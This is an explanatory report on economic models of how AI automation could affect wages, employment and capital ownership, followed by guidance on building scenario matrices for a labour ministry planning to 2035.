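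The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

If machines can do a fraction Φ of the tasks, and the economy has *K* units of capital (the machines) and *L* units of labour, output is

*Y* = *A* [*K*^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + *L*^((σ−1)/σ) (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where *A* is productivity. With σ = 0.5 and one unit of labour, this simplifies to

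*Y* = *A* / [Φ²/*K* + (1−Φ)²]

The wage equals the output that one more unit of labour would add, which is *Y*²(1−Φ)²/*A*. The table shows the results for a productivity of 1 and four units of capital.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return on each unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 0.68 | 42% |
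| 80% | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

At first the machines are useless because they can't do any of the tasks. Once they can do half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half. Each automated task then gets eight units of capital, while each remaining task gets only two units of labour. Labour is the scarce input, so wages rise. The wage peaks at about 2.62 when machines can do 55% of the tasks.

After that, people crowd into fewer tasks. When 80% of tasks are automated, each remaining task gets five units of labour and each automated task gets five units of capital. Labour is then no longer scarcer than capital, so it earns no more than capital does.

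The threshold is at Φ = *K*/(*K* + *L*), which is 4/5 here. Beyond it, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people work alongside machines at tasks that either could do. One more worker then adds as much as one more machine, so the wage equals *A* however many machines there are. If machines can do 90% of the tasks, doubling the capital from 4 to 8 raises output from 5 to 9 but leaves the wage at 1. Labour becomes scarce again only when capital passes 9 units, and with 19 units the wage is 3.61. If machines can do everything, no amount of capital raises the wage.

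In the model, automation raises wages up to a peak and then lowers them, so two centuries of machines raising wages are a poor guide to what happens next. Economists disagree about where the peak is. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that, in a competitive economy, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. It estimates that the present share is above that level, so more automation would raise average wages even as the labour share fell. But the values Korinek and Suh chose for today's economy put it just past the peak, with a labour share of 66%, whereas wages would be highest at about 71%. They chose those values to match the current labour share, not to locate the peak, so this is weak evidence that the decline has begun.

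### Four simulated futures

Automation also makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra capital raises wages as long as labour is scarce. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated this in four scenarios, taking the dates for full automation from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's guess that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

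| Scenario | What machines can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, for ever | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise almost in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
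| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but never the hardest ones | Grows quickly, then more slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the values they chose, the wage starts at about 1.4, and full automation reduces it to 0.5, a fall of almost two-thirds.

The bout of automation is the most awkward scenario for a planner. Wages collapse even though some tasks still require people, and they stay low for several years until investors have built enough machines to make labour scarce again. A government that saw the collapse might conclude that human workers were no longer needed and close training colleges whose graduates it would need a decade later.

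In these simulations, wages keep growing in the long run if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9%. Above 18%, automation outpaces investment and wages fall to *A*. These percentages depend on generous assumptions about how much a machine produces, so the finding that there is a best speed of automation is more useful than the 9% figure itself.

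Two extensions of the model push wages in opposite directions. If land and minerals, whose supply is fixed, receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the shortage limits how many machines are worth building. If machines also do research, productivity (*A*) rises, and so does the wage, which equals *A*. In the extreme case of a growth explosion, even a worker with no bargaining power would become rich.

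### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, reaches a conclusion that sounds more comforting. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that developers eventually learn how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute, which includes robots, grows without limit.

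He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy, food and transport are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary. Machines eventually take over every bottleneck, because an economy that grows without limit can't rely on a fixed number of people for something essential. They may never take over some supplementary work, because the compute is more valuable elsewhere.

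People can still do bottleneck work alongside machines. Someone who does so saves the compute that would otherwise be needed, and her wage settles at

wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace her

People in supplementary jobs earn less than this. If they earned more, it would pay to replace them.

Carlsmith's estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain give a rough idea of where the ceiling on wages might be. His central figure, 10¹⁵ operations a second, is about what one Nvidia H100 chip does. Customers were renting H100s for $2.74 an hour in October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

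| Operations a second needed to replace a worker | H100 chips | Ceiling on the hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³, the bottom of Carlsmith's signal-counting range | 0.01 | 3 cents |
| 10¹⁵, his central estimate | 1 | $2.74 |
| 10¹⁷, the top of that range | 100 | $274 |
| 10¹⁸, the highest figure Restrepo uses | 1,000 | $2,740 |

A wage ceiling of $2.74 would be a disaster for almost any worker in a rich country, while one of $2,740 would affect hardly anybody. We can't tell from brain estimates which is closer to the truth. The rent would also change. If one H100 could do a lawyer's job, law firms would bid its rent far above $2.74, and chip makers would then make more chips until the rent fell again. Rents already move quickly, as EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows for two newer chips in a single week of November. For manual jobs, the ceiling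 also includes the cost of a robot body.

Labour's share of income tends to zero as machines' computing power grows, even if wages never fall. It can't exceed people's share of the total computing power of people and machines. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, eight billion people supply 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. When machines supply the same amount, workers can receive at most half of all income, and when machines supply 99 times as much, at most 1%.

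Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce what they did before. If they could earn more in the zone than outside it, the economy would be wasting their labour, which a competitive economy doesn't do. So they must earn at least as much outside.

The proof has a weakness for people working now, because it compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, whereas they already use many machines. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage is 1 when machines can do nothing and 1 when they can do everything, so full automation leaves workers no worse off than they were without machines. But someone earning 2.56 halfway through automation loses 61% of her pay by the end. People who moved to Restrepo's zone could bring their skills, but to keep their current wages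 they would also need to bring today's computers and factories, most of which belong to other people.

### What separates the two models

The two models have more similar end points than the papers' summaries suggest. In both, people earn what the machines that could replace them would earn, and almost all income eventually goes to the owners of machines. The models differ mainly in three assumptions.

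Restrepo lets the cost of replacing people vary from task to task, so workers can move to the tasks that are most expensive for machines to do. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour at every automated task, so workers have no such tasks to move to once machines can do everything.

In Korinek and Suh's model, people's savings fund the machines, and those savings respond to profits, while Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing.

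The most important assumption for the next few decades is what limits automation. If the limit is compute, Restrepo finds that machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout, although some groups lose ground for a while. If the limit is algorithms, there is already enough compute to use each breakthrough when it arrives. Wages for the affected skill can then drop suddenly, and they always do when machines learn the last task that only people with that skill could do. Korinek and Suh's simulations resemble this second case because, as long as labour is scarce, machines take over each task as soon as it can be automated. This helps explain why they find that wages collapse, while Restrepo finds that wages can follow a smooth path.

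In *Discussion*, their conference response to Restrepo's work, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would benefit. They point out that moving to full automation from today's partial automation is different from moving to it from no automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Restrepo's model assumes that workers are paid what their labour adds to output, but the three economists worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying them that much.

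They also question his production function. It assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling labour and compute always doubles the value people get. But rare earth minerals might run short, and people devote a larger share of their spending to health care, education and entertainment as they grow richer. Some people also want to work for its own sake. However, Thompson and colleagues think that unlimited growth doesn't require machines to do everything. For example, nobody would pay to watch a computer run a marathon, but the economy could keep growing with human athletes in it.

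Their last objection is that compute may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018. A study of tasks that computer vision could already do estimated that people would remain cheaper than machines for decades at some of them, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But if growth in chip supply slows, today's workers will spend their careers in the transition, and the long-run results will matter less to them.

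### Comparative advantage

The best-known reason to expect work for everyone is comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by doing whatever they are least bad at and trading for the rest. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay by Noah Smith on his economics blog Noahpinion, applies it to machines that are better than people at every task. In his example, a given amount of compute produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The compute therefore goes to engineering and the person works as the doctor, even though the machine would produce five times as much value in that job.

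This works only while compute is too scarce to do both jobs. Suppose chip makers expand supply until the best remaining engineering project is worth $900 an hour. The next chip then goes into medicine, where the human doctor competes with a machine that does five times as much work in an hour. She can charge at most a fifth of what the machine costs, which is $180 an hour if the compute rents for $900 and $10 if the rent falls to $50.

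Noahpinion replies that compute never becomes too cheap, because a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for it. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from comparative advantage. In the basic versions of Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's model, the return on machines settles at a constant as they multiply, and so does the wage. Noahpinion's better argument is that chips are hard to make. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, which could keep compute scarce for a long time.

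Comparative advantage guarantees that trade between people and machines benefits both sides, but it does not determine the terms. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, compares workers with horses, which still have a comparative advantage in something but lost most of their economic value to the combustion engine. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the principle does not ensure a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above subsistence. *Why I’m worried about job loss* likewise argues that the principle is consistent with a world in which people keep a few leftover tasks at a fraction of their present wages.

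Noahpinion accepts part of this. Horses lost out because they needed land and human attention that motor vehicles used more profitably, and people and data centres both need energy and land. If AI's owners could outbid everyone else for energy, people might not be able to afford food or fuel, whatever their comparative advantage. Noahpinion therefore favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can use. It also raises a concern about the speed of change. If machines replaced doctors but people were needed in the job again within ten years, medical schools would have declined in the meantime.

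### Jobs that society keeps for people

Societies could also decide to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, reserving enough tasks in this way keeps labour scarce, so wages can grow even after machines could technically do everything.

Society may have to reserve a large share of tasks for people to keep wages above their level under full automation. In the worked example with four units of capital, reserving 20% of tasks leaves the wage at 1, no higher than under full automation, and reaching the peak wage of 2.62 requires reserving 45%. A share smaller than 20% raises the wage above that level only if there is much more capital. For a share of 10%, it takes more than nine units of capital per unit of labour. Priests, judges and lawmakers, whose work might be reserved for people, make up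 a tiny fraction of the workforce.

Slowing automation to protect wages also reduces output. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible in their baseline AGI scenario. The government lets automation run freely until year 14 and then slows it down. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

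Korinek lists eight reasons why demand for human work may last and expects most of them to weaken. Four are temporary barriers:

- Companies need time to build and install the machines.
- Machines need practice to learn unwritten skills.
- Customers may not trust them.
- Laws require people in certain roles.

During this period a doctor or a financial adviser may become a "human veneer" who passes on a machine's advice. The job would still exist in name, but there seems little reason for it to keep paying a specialist's salary.

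The other four reasons may last longer. Some people want a therapist who has really felt pain, sports fans want to see human athletes, many religions require a human celebrant, and someone has to tell AI systems what people value. But Korinek thinks that customers who insist on a person will have to give up more and more quality. A patient might pay extra for a human surgeon who is slightly worse than the machine, but probably not for one whose patients are three times as likely to die.

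Unlike reserved jobs, Restrepo's supplementary jobs are open to machines, so their pay stays under the ceiling however rich the customers become. A law that only people may serve as judges would remove the ceiling for judges, as long as parties couldn't take their disputes to a machine arbitrator.

### Physical work

Because robots lag behind office software, people might keep physical jobs long after machines have taken the rest. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) model this with one sector for work that someone can do remotely and another for work that requires a body in a particular place, including skilled jobs such as surgery and classroom teaching. They assume that the sectors complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, so more intelligence brings diminishing gains when the physical sector doesn't grow.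 They call this effect intelligence saturation.

As AI takes over remote work, people move into physical jobs. AI makes those jobs more productive, which raises pay, but the newcomers compete with existing workers, which lowers it. In the baseline simulation, with the amount of capital fixed, wages rise and then fall. Kording and Marinescu set two of the model's weights to illustrate this pattern, so the simulation shows that it is possible but not that it is likely.

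In further simulations, AI takes over all remote work within five years while the quantity of AI keeps growing. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly, unless virtual products can easily replace physical ones. In that case, wages dip before recovering and continuing to grow. More physical capital also helps raise wages, because workers who move from offices to building sites need tools.

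The argument fails if robots catch up, because the model assumes that machines replace people far less easily in physical work than in remote work. That assumption fits cognitive parity but not human parity. Kording and Marinescu defend it by noting that robots get cheaper much more slowly than computing does, although the average price of an industrial robot still fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. Their model also lets people change sectors without cost. In practice, a 55-year-old accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician and may never be a good one, so a rising average wage could hide heavy losses among people like him.

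### Lower wages or fewer jobs?

The models in this section have no unemployment, because wages fall until employers are willing to hire everyone who wants a job. The collapses in the simulations are therefore in pay rather than employment.

Wages can't fall freely in real labour markets. Suppose a machine can do a clerk's work for $5 an hour. If the legal minimum wage is $12, her employer will use the machine, and she will be unemployed. If there is no minimum wage, she can keep the job at $5. If she can live on a pension or benefits instead, she may stop looking for work, and she will not appear in the official unemployment rate. The same machine could therefore cause unemployment in one country, poverty among people with jobs in another and early retirement in a third.

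Planners need to know whether machines will take over some jobs or hold down wages in all of them, because the remedies differ. Retraining helps workers who have lost their jobs if other jobs still pay well, as in an algorithm-limited transition where machines have learned bookkeeping but not plumbing. It does little for them if no job can pay more than $5. A wage subsidy would help in that case by raising their income, though it wouldn't make their work more valuable.

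### Who owns the machines

In the worked example, moving from 50% automation to full automation raises output from 3.2 to 5. The income of a worker who owns no capital falls 61%, from 2.56 to 1. If she also owned all four units of capital, her income would rise 56%, from 3.2 to 5. Whether she gains or loses from the same change in technology depends only on how much capital she owns.

Few people are in the second position. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, quotes Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, as saying that the richest 1% of American households hold more wealth than the bottom 90%, and that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets. A house or a small pension fund would not replace a salary.

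Korinek argues that redistributing a small part of the extra output would be enough to compensate everyone whose labour lost value, leaving nobody worse off. In the example, restoring the worker's income takes 1.56, or 39% of the income from capital, and owners would still have almost four times as much as before. Growth makes a fixed payment easier to afford, so the difficult period comes early, when wages have fallen but the machines have not yet produced much extra wealth to share.

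Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land or oil, and distributing the income from it. Both depend on a government being able to collect money from the owners of the compute. If a country's call centres and accounting firms lost their work to data centres abroad, its government would have few owners it could tax to compensate the many people affected.

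## How is a scenario matrix built, and where does a singularity scenario fit in it?

A labour ministry can't sensibly plan for a single future, because economists disagree about whether wages would collapse if machines could do all the work, and forecasters disagree about when machines could do it. A scenario matrix lets the ministry compare several futures. The planner picks two critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and that nobody can predict with confidence, and crosses them to make a grid in which each cell is a scenario. If one of the uncertainties is what machines can do, the singularity scenario fills half the grid rather than one cell, because machines that match people could spread through the economy quickly or slowly.

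### Where the method comes from

Herman Kahn, an American physicist, began writing scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He worked out step by step how a nuclear war might start and what each side could do next, because he thought people who refused to imagine such a war couldn't plan for one. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener applied the approach to society in general. They described a "surprise-free" future in which current trends continued, then variations on it.

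Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor, and Ted Newland turned scenarios into a business method at the oil company Shell. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell brought Wack in to win the attention of its most senior executives, and he focused on telling plausible stories about how the world around the company might change. Wack (1985) explained in *Scenarios* that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s their errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) repeats his main complaint, that forecasts tend to fail when companies need them most, just before a change that makes a whole strategy obsolete.

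Wack looked first for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the towns downstream will flood within days. For an employment ministry, the number of people who will be 25 or older in 2035 is largely predetermined, because they are all at least 16 already and only migration and deaths can change their number. Once planners have set these elements aside, they can see what remains uncertain.

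Peter Schwartz, who succeeded Wack at Shell, popularised the two-by-two grid in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). The grid combines two uncertainties, each with two outcomes, to make four stories. A committee can remember four stories, but probably not the eight that a third uncertainty would produce.

### The steps

A national employment ministry building a scenario matrix would begin by choosing a question and a time horizon. It might ask, "Which training places and taxes should we commit to now, if they still have to work in 2035?" Every scenario would then have to cover jobs, pay, tax revenue and the demand for training. "What will AI do to jobs?" would be too vague, because planners couldn't tell from it which details to include.

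Next the planners list everything that could change the answer, such as ageing, migration, trade, energy prices, licensing laws, what machines can do and how quickly employers adopt them. They rank each item by how much it matters and how uncertain it is. Ageing matters a great deal but is largely predetermined, so they include it in every scenario. They leave out office rents, which are uncertain but make little difference.

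The planners then choose the two items that rank highest on both counts, which takes more judgement than it seems to. Teigland and Wiberg (2025), in *AI and Digitalisation's Impact on EU's Future Labour Market*, also looked ahead to 2035, but their two axes were countries' willingness to integrate and whether organisations use digital technology to explore new possibilities or to do existing work more efficiently. Neither axis measures how capable machines become, so a ministry that used their grid could finish the exercise without considering a singularity scenario.

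The ministry in this example chooses capability and diffusion. The publisher Tim O'Reilly considers these the most obvious pair for AI and jobs, because they test whether AI is unprecedented or just another powerful technology.

Crossing the two axes gives four cells. The planners discard any cell that contradicts itself and write a narrative for each of the rest, explaining how the country gets there from 2026 and who does what. Sometimes they discover only at this stage that no believable path leads to a cell.

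### More than two uncertainties

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s to handle problems with too many factors for a simple grid. The analyst lists the possible values of every factor, forms all the combinations, and removes any containing two values that can't occur together. Checking pairs takes much less work than checking every combination. Nine factors with two values each make 2⁹ = 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values, and ruling out one pair removes 128 combinations.

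In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used this method to build a set of scenarios about advanced AI. Its researchers started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed largely independent. They turned each into a yes-or-no question and reduced the combinations to about ten stories. For example, they ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in scenarios where AI had not greatly sped up AI research, because they thought AI would then be less of a national security priority. That is a political judgement rather than a logical contradiction, so another team could reasonably keep the combination.

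They also dropped a case they considered plausible, in which anyone can download a powerful model but nobody misuses one on a large scale. They thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers. That may be true, but a reader who doesn't know they left out this good outcome could think it is impossible.

If the employment ministry added a third uncertainty, whether economic growth stays ordinary or runs away, it would have eight combinations. Runaway growth requires machines that can do nearly all work and are widely used. Three of the eight combine runaway growth with machines that do not meet one or both conditions, so the planners could drop them and write five narratives.

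### How slow could diffusion be?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. Researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, people start using the products, and finally organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

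The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, when the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Doctors use AI without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it, and 76% of the doctors in one study the AI Futures Project cites used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

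Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that having or trying a tool is not diffusion. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some barriers are unrelated to the quality of the technology. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of the delay are obvious.

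The ministry needs to know the share of paid hours that machines take over, which none of the surveys of doctors and lawyers measures. The figure for working hours comes closer to measuring this and supports slow diffusion, but it dates from 2024, when few AI tools could complete a long task alone. The two camps disagree less about manual work, since the AI Futures Project accepts that robots and factories face more barriers than software does.

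Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that too few people take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously. They also use a two-by-two grid, but theirs sorts opinions rather than futures. The scenario in the ministry's matrix closest to their missing quadrant is parity with slow diffusion.

### A matrix for 2035

The ministry's imaginary country has 10 million workers, who earn $40,000 on average, and its companies make $200 billion in profits. The government taxes wages at 35% and profits at 15%, so it collects $170 billion a year.

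In the parity scenarios, machines match people at nearly all work by the end of 2030 and can cover 95% of today's working hours, which gives employers five years to respond. In the scenarios short of parity, machines can cover 30% by 2035. Employers hand over 10% of the hours machines can cover if diffusion is slow and 60% if it is fast.

The planners also assume that two-thirds of the people whose work disappears find other jobs, except under parity with fast diffusion. In that case only a quarter do, because employers quickly give the new jobs to machines too. The figures for pay and profits are the planners' guesses, chosen to fit the economic theory, and none of these numbers is a forecast.

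| In 2035 | Short of parity, slow diffusion | Short of parity, fast diffusion | Parity, slow diffusion | Parity, fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours taken over by machines | 3% | 18% | 9.5% | 57% |
| People in work | 9.9 million | 9.4 million | 9.7 million | 5.7 million |
| Average pay | $44,000 | $46,000 | $42,000 | $30,000 |
| Profits | $220 billion | $300 billion | $250 billion | $800 billion |
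| Tax revenue | $185 billion | $196 billion | $180 billion | $180 billion |
| Displaced people who move to new jobs | 200,000 | 1.2 million | 630,000 | 1.4 million |

**If machines stay short of parity and diffusion is slow**, they take over tasks within jobs more often than whole jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) also suggests this may happen. For example, a clerk types less and deals with more complaints. The ministry mainly has to update existing courses.

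**Short of parity, fast diffusion.** Bookkeeping, customer support and routine programming shrink within a few years, while building and care work continue. Average pay rises because the remaining work is in demand, but 1.2 million people have to change jobs. *Scenarios for the Impact of Intelligent Automation on Work* (2019), from the EU-funded research project Technequality, describes a similar scenario in which employers compete fiercely for the right skills while many workers have trained for jobs that did not yet rely on these machines. The ministry needs to provide short courses for adults early.

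In the **parity, slow diffusion** scenario, machines could do almost everything, but they are expensive, the law requires a person in many roles, and factories can't build robots fast enough. Pay rises less than in the first scenario because employers can threaten to buy a machine. By 2035 the country has lost only 300,000 jobs, half as many as when weaker machines spread quickly, but employers could hand over another 85% of today's working hours to machines. A 20-year-old choosing a career in 2035 faces a very different future than in the first scenario, although the employment figures are similar.

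**Parity, fast diffusion.** About 4.3 million people have no work. The country loses seven times as many jobs as in the second scenario, but only slightly more people move into new ones. Most of those who don't find new jobs need an income rather than retraining.

Tax revenue is the same in both parity scenarios, and higher than today. With slow diffusion, 79% of it comes from wages, but with fast diffusion only 33% does. If half the profits in the fast-diffusion scenario went to foreign owners whom the government couldn't tax, revenue would fall from $180 billion to $120 billion. Paying each person without work $15,000 a year would cost nearly $65 billion.

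The speed of the losses also affects who bears them. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. In the first three scenarios, employers hand over at most 2% of hours a year to machines, so they could cut staff just by not replacing retirees. School-leavers would suffer most, and few of them would appear in the redundancy figures. In the last scenario, employers hand over about 11% a year, and mass redundancies are hard to avoid.

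### Four places to put the scenario

The ministry has put parity at the end of an axis, which lets the planners change one factor at a time. Diffusion is fast in both the second and fourth scenarios, so the difference between them comes from capability. However, the grid gives an extreme possibility as much space as an ordinary one. Teigland and Wiberg describe the scenarios in a matrix as equally plausible, but giving them equal space is not evidence that they are.

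Planners could instead put the singularity scenario in a list with others, such as a long recession and a trade war. A list is quick to write, and each scenario can have whatever plot suits it. But the scenarios differ in many ways at once, so if a policy fails in one of them, it is hard to tell why. A list also leaves out combinations of scenarios. A trade war that cut off the supply of chips would greatly change a singularity scenario, but a list that treats the two separately wouldn't show how.

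Planners can also assume parity in every scenario and vary something else, such as who owns the machines. They then have to consider questions that the ministry's matrix barely touches, including whether the state should own computing power or reserve some jobs for people. This is probably the best way to design policies for a world at parity, but it is a poor way to decide how much to spend on them, because no scenario shows what happens if parity never comes. A ministry that worked only from such scenarios might shrink nursing colleges that it later needed.

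The last option is to write an ordinary plan and then test it against parity as an unlikely shock, much as a regulator tests a bank against a crash. This quickly exposes the weakest parts of the plan, such as an unemployment fund designed for 500,000 claimants, which would fail at once with 4.3 million. But treating parity as a shock leaves out slow diffusion and obscures the years beforehand, when the ministry might see parity coming and act. Busy officials may also skip a chapter about an event labelled "unlikely".

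For a ministry deciding on training places and taxes, the axis is the best of these options, because the right decision depends on how widely the technology is adopted as well as on what it can do. The shock is also worth adding because it takes little extra work.

### Can anyone script a singularity?

Vinge thought people would have to discard their models at the singularity. If he was right, a table of wages and tax revenue after that point would have no basis. Narayanan and Kapoor make a milder version of this objection. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They don't give scenarios for 2035 or 2045, and think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence.

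The ministry can reply that its scenario assumes parity, not an unknowable event, and that much of the scenario is about the ministry itself. It knows roughly what pensions it will owe in 2035. It also knows that a payroll tax raises less when fewer people are on payrolls, whatever the machines are like.

This reply works for coarse quantities but not for detailed stories. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI's future. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but report that his predictions about its social effects were, on the whole, not even in the right direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record is limited evidence, but it is discouraging for a labour ministry, which can leave the technology vague but needs to know the social effects.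 Its planners would do better to end the script a few years after parity, as the 2035 matrix does, than to attempt the same table for 2060.

### Are the axes independent?

The matrix treats capability and diffusion as separate, but machines that match people could also speed up diffusion by installing software, training staff, designing robots and filling in regulators' forms. CFG's researchers left rapid uptake and job losses out of their nine main factors because they thought both depended heavily on what AI can do. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to help cut red tape. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that if AI can do everything people can do, but better, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left. The matrix cell that combines parity with slow diffusion would then be empty.

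It is not a tautology, because being able to do a job is different from doing it. Machines that match people could still be too expensive to use, and someone has to build them. According to the International Federation of Robotics, companies around the world installed a little over half a million industrial robots in 2024, far fewer than the number of manual workers in a single large country. Parliament could also refuse to grant machines medical licences, however capable they were.

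The cell is therefore possible, which is enough to include it in the matrix. How likely it is depends on how parity and the speed of diffusion are related. Suppose the planners put the chance of parity at 20% and the chance of fast diffusion at 30%. If the two are independent, parity with fast diffusion has a 6% chance and parity with slow diffusion 14%. If parity would make fast diffusion 80% likely, the chances are 16% and 4%.

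Even Narayanan (2026), the leading advocate of slow diffusion, allows for some dependence. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defends his framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. But he doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

One remedy is to make the diffusion axis measure delay instead of total use. The delay would run from when a machine can do a task at a competitive price until half of employers use it. Better machines would then increase total use without automatically moving the country along the axis, although they might still shorten the delay.

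O'Reilly's solution is to merge capability and adoption into one axis, the scale and speed of AI's impact. His second axis is whether companies use AI to do the same work more cheaply or to do more. The World Economic Forum's *Eight Futures of Work* (2018) also combined technological change and its diffusion into one variable, then crossed it with two others, learning and workers' mobility. The report acknowledged that even these three influence one another. According to Futurescreening's (2015) summary of research on Wack's papers, a single variable never moves alone in the real world.

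If the employment ministry merges the axes, it loses the scenario in which machines reach parity with humans but spread slowly. That scenario gives the government the most time to shift its taxes from wages to profits before it has to. It therefore seems better to keep both axes and tell readers that they are related.

### What "stylised" leaves out

Economists call a scenario stylised when it leaves out details on purpose so that readers can see the mechanism. The ministry's matrix has one average wage and a single date for parity, and it leaves out regions, elections and which companies make the machines. Much of this simplification does no harm. For example, if a robot replaces a warehouse worker, the government loses the same payroll tax whoever built the robot.

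A scenario is misleading if it leaves out something that would change the decision. In the second scenario, average pay rises to $46,000, but the average would be the same if 3 million specialists earned $80,000 and the other 6.4 million workers earned $30,000, a quarter less than today's average. A ministry that looked only at the average might cut wage support when two-thirds of workers needed it.

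Stylised scenarios often neglect institutions as well. beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) quotes Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who mock writers on AGI for treating it as a magical solvent that will dissolve the impurities of human institutions and leave only progress. The ministry's matrix has a similar fault. In its last scenario, 4.3 million people lose their work within five years, apparently without any response from unions, courts or voters.

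The most serious omission for this ministry is cognitive parity, when machines match people at computer work but not yet at physical work. Neither end of the capability axis describes that situation, in which the ministry would badly need to know how many carers to train. The ministry could divide the axis into three, with cognitive parity in the middle, and write two more narratives.

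## How have governments, central banks and researchers used such scenarios?

Governments, central banks and researchers have mostly used scenarios about AI and jobs to make officials and executives consider a wider range of futures. Few have estimated how many people would lose their jobs, and most have assumed that machines can do office work while people still do manual work.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British ministries five futures to test their plans against. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is meant for companies. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) asked policymakers to prepare for three of the scenarios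 he had simulated with Suh.

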